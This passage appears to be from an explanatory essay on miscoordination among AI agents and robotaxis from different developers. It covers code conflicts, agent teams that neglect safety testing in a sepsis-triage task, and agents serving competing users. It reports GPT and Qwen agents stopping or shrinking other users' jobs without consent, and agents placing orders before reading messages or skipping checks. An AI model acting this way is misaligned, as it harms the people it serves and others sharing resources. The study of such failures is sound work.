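Other standoffs have different explanations. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a Cybercab got stuck between two Waymos a week later, and that its passenger said one of them had turned into the wrong lane. If so, the cause was a driving error, not a clash of habits. Cars of the same make can also get in each other's way. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes two Waymos that touched at low speed while turning round in a dead-end street and blocked a third. To find out whether mixing different makes adds to the risk, researchers would need to compare how often cars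 get stuck with their own make and with others, as a cross-play matrix does for agents in games.

Hammond and colleagues simulated a clash of driving conventions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers chose opposite conventions on purpose, so the result shows how badly such a clash can go, but not how common it is.

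### Overwritten work

Agents that share a codebase can undo or block each other's changes. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a web game. In the largest groups, agents using Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and agents using Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of these were added to the shared program. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

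Within their own groups, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most of these conflicts by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. The conflicts were miscoordination because the agents had the same goal. However, every group consisted of copies of one model, and agents from different developers might also disagree about how to divide the work or when a file is free to edit.

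### Problems that each agent leaves to another

A team can also fail because each member does its own part and nobody checks the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders.

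The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95 per cent target meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each, for an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

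With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed that it was missing patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix reduced the difference to 4 points. This is a statistical association based on labels from a Claude model, but it is consistent with the results of the remedies.

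The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Together these steps raised the catch rate by 32 percentage points, to about the level of single agents. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was 3 to 17 percentage points, and diffusion of responsibility explained it less well.

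All the agents worked for the same project, so conflicts of interest did not cause the lower safety scores. But those scores came with lower costs, so part of the gap reflects a different trade-off between safety and cost rather than waste.

### Messages that mean different things

AI agents can misunderstand each other even when their messages arrive intact. For example, a supplier's agent might propose a delivery time and treat silence as consent, while the customer's agent treats an unanswered proposal as withdrawn. The truck would then arrive at a locked warehouse, even though both companies wanted the delivery and either rule would have worked if both agents had used it. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had similar difficulty when they interpreted a signal in opposite ways.

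Messages can also go out of date. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* discusses the AI Village, an experiment in which models from several developers work alongside one another. The article warns that agents may pick up another agent's false claim, record it and base decisions on it. GPT-5.4, one of the participants, said that an outdated note misleads everyone who reads it later.

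### One agent for each user

In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, the agents worked for different people. The study compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had their own agent. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with teams whose agents could send messages:

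| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a deadline for code changes | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic | Patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

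In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the message.

These results mix miscoordination with conflicting interests. The researchers' jobs needed more than the budget allowed, and not every code change could meet the deadline, so someone had to lose. The scores measured the total benefit to the group, while each team agent served one person. Some agents were openly competitive: GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, although Opus 5 never did.

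Still, much of the loss benefited nobody. Teams used part of the computing budget on jobs they never finished, and many agents did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

The remedies also suggest that miscoordination was a large part of the problem. Telling Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority raised their score on the code changes to about 97 per cent of the best plan's, even though the users still wanted different things. When the ordering system blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns of failed cases, compared with 46 per cent in unchanged reruns.

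In the clinic, by contrast, the main fault seems to have been a poor default habit that the agents shared. Opus 5 agents often had the facts they needed but booked the patient on a later day. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on what other callers said and finish the booking raised the team's success rate to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's.

Paliskara and colleagues report results for one model at a time, so their study does not show how much better or worse a team of agents from different developers would do. Repeating the tasks with mixed teams and a shared goal would separate the effect of mixing developers from the effect of competing users.

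### Does similar training make the problem small?

Models from different developers learn from much the same text, and they matched each other's answers more often than people did. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from similar base models may also find it easier to reason about one another. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models communicate better, except when decisions must be made in a split second or communication is private or requires substantial resources.

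But agents that think alike also make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that when 30 agents started work on a game, 18 of them independently gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents shared a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

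*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how a small difference between agents can help. Groups of nine agents chose where to send their jobs. The results imply that option A could complete six jobs and the other option two, so a group could finish the maximum of eight only by splitting its jobs between the two. Each agent's prompt contained a number. When all nine numbers were the same, 17 of 24 groups using the model Sol sent every job to A and finished six. The other seven groups sent nearly every job to the other option and finished two to four.

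The researchers then redistributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one. The number of jobs sent to A barely changed, from 160 to 158 out of 216, but nine groups now finished all eight jobs. As in the matching games, similarity is a handicap when agents need to make different choices, such as when two cars meet in a narrow lane and one must reverse.

A failure can also stop every copy of a system at once. Fortune (2026) reports that more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze simultaneously in Wuhan on 31 March, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. Using several makers' systems might limit such failures, but it would create more encounters between programs that behave differently. Variety also does not guarantee good results. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that sophisticated agents built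 on diverse models did worse than simple agents when resources were scarce, though those agents were competing.

### Standards and published conventions

A technical standard is a convention that its users have written down and agreed to follow. For example, car makers could agree that when two driverless cars meet in a narrow street, the one with the lower registration number reverses. The opposite rule would work equally well, so the car makers have to agree on one.

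A standard only helps if the systems recognise that it applies. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents must know when they need to coordinate and on what, and must connect the same messages to the same actions. Their two driving models each followed a sensible rule, but the rules came from different countries. A standard also doesn't cover situations its designers failed to foresee.

Publishing conventions requires less agreement than setting an industry standard. If one carmaker announces that its cars flash their lights before giving way, other makers can adapt. But one maker has to commit to its rule first. Otherwise, two makers may adapt to each other at the same time and just swap rules, like players in the lever game who copy each other.

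### Testing with rivals' systems

Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Joint tests before release could reveal clashes that no developer would find alone, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six systems from different developers form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, and updating one system affects five pairs and ten groups. Testing only pairs could miss a three-way standoff like the one in Austin. Developers would also have to give rivals access to unreleased systems, or at least to accurate simulations of them.

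### Falling back on caution

A system that cannot predict its partner can often avoid a collision by stopping, but if every system stops, none gets through. Waymo's cars had a related problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. They could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The surge in requests nevertheless caused delays that added to the congestion.

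A Waymo lawyer later called the usual precaution counterproductive in those conditions, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). Waymo concluded that cars sometimes need to proceed without an answer. A cautious car therefore needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Two stopped cars could break the tie at random, as the lever players did, each backing up with probability 1/2 per attempt. The chance of their still being stuck after five attempts would be 1 in 32.

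### Putting someone in charge

With a coordinator, agents do not have to guess what others will do, and a single agent can sometimes replace the team. In a Stanford study described by The Decoder, a single agent did at least as well as a team on two reasoning tests when both had the same computing budget. The researchers' explanation was that information can get lost whenever one agent hands work to another.

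Appointing a leader is less reliable. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget setting, every version of a team lead improved results. In their personal-assistant setting, allowing only the lead to place the order worked no better than running the task again, probably because the lead could still order before reading its messages. Naming one agent chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

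Separate companies may also refuse to let a rival's agent direct theirs. The owner of a shared platform can avoid this problem by building in rules that apply to every agent, such as a requirement to read messages before placing an order. The developers then do not have to agree on anything. Cars in a narrow street have no such platform, so their makers would need a common standard or a traffic authority that could impose one.
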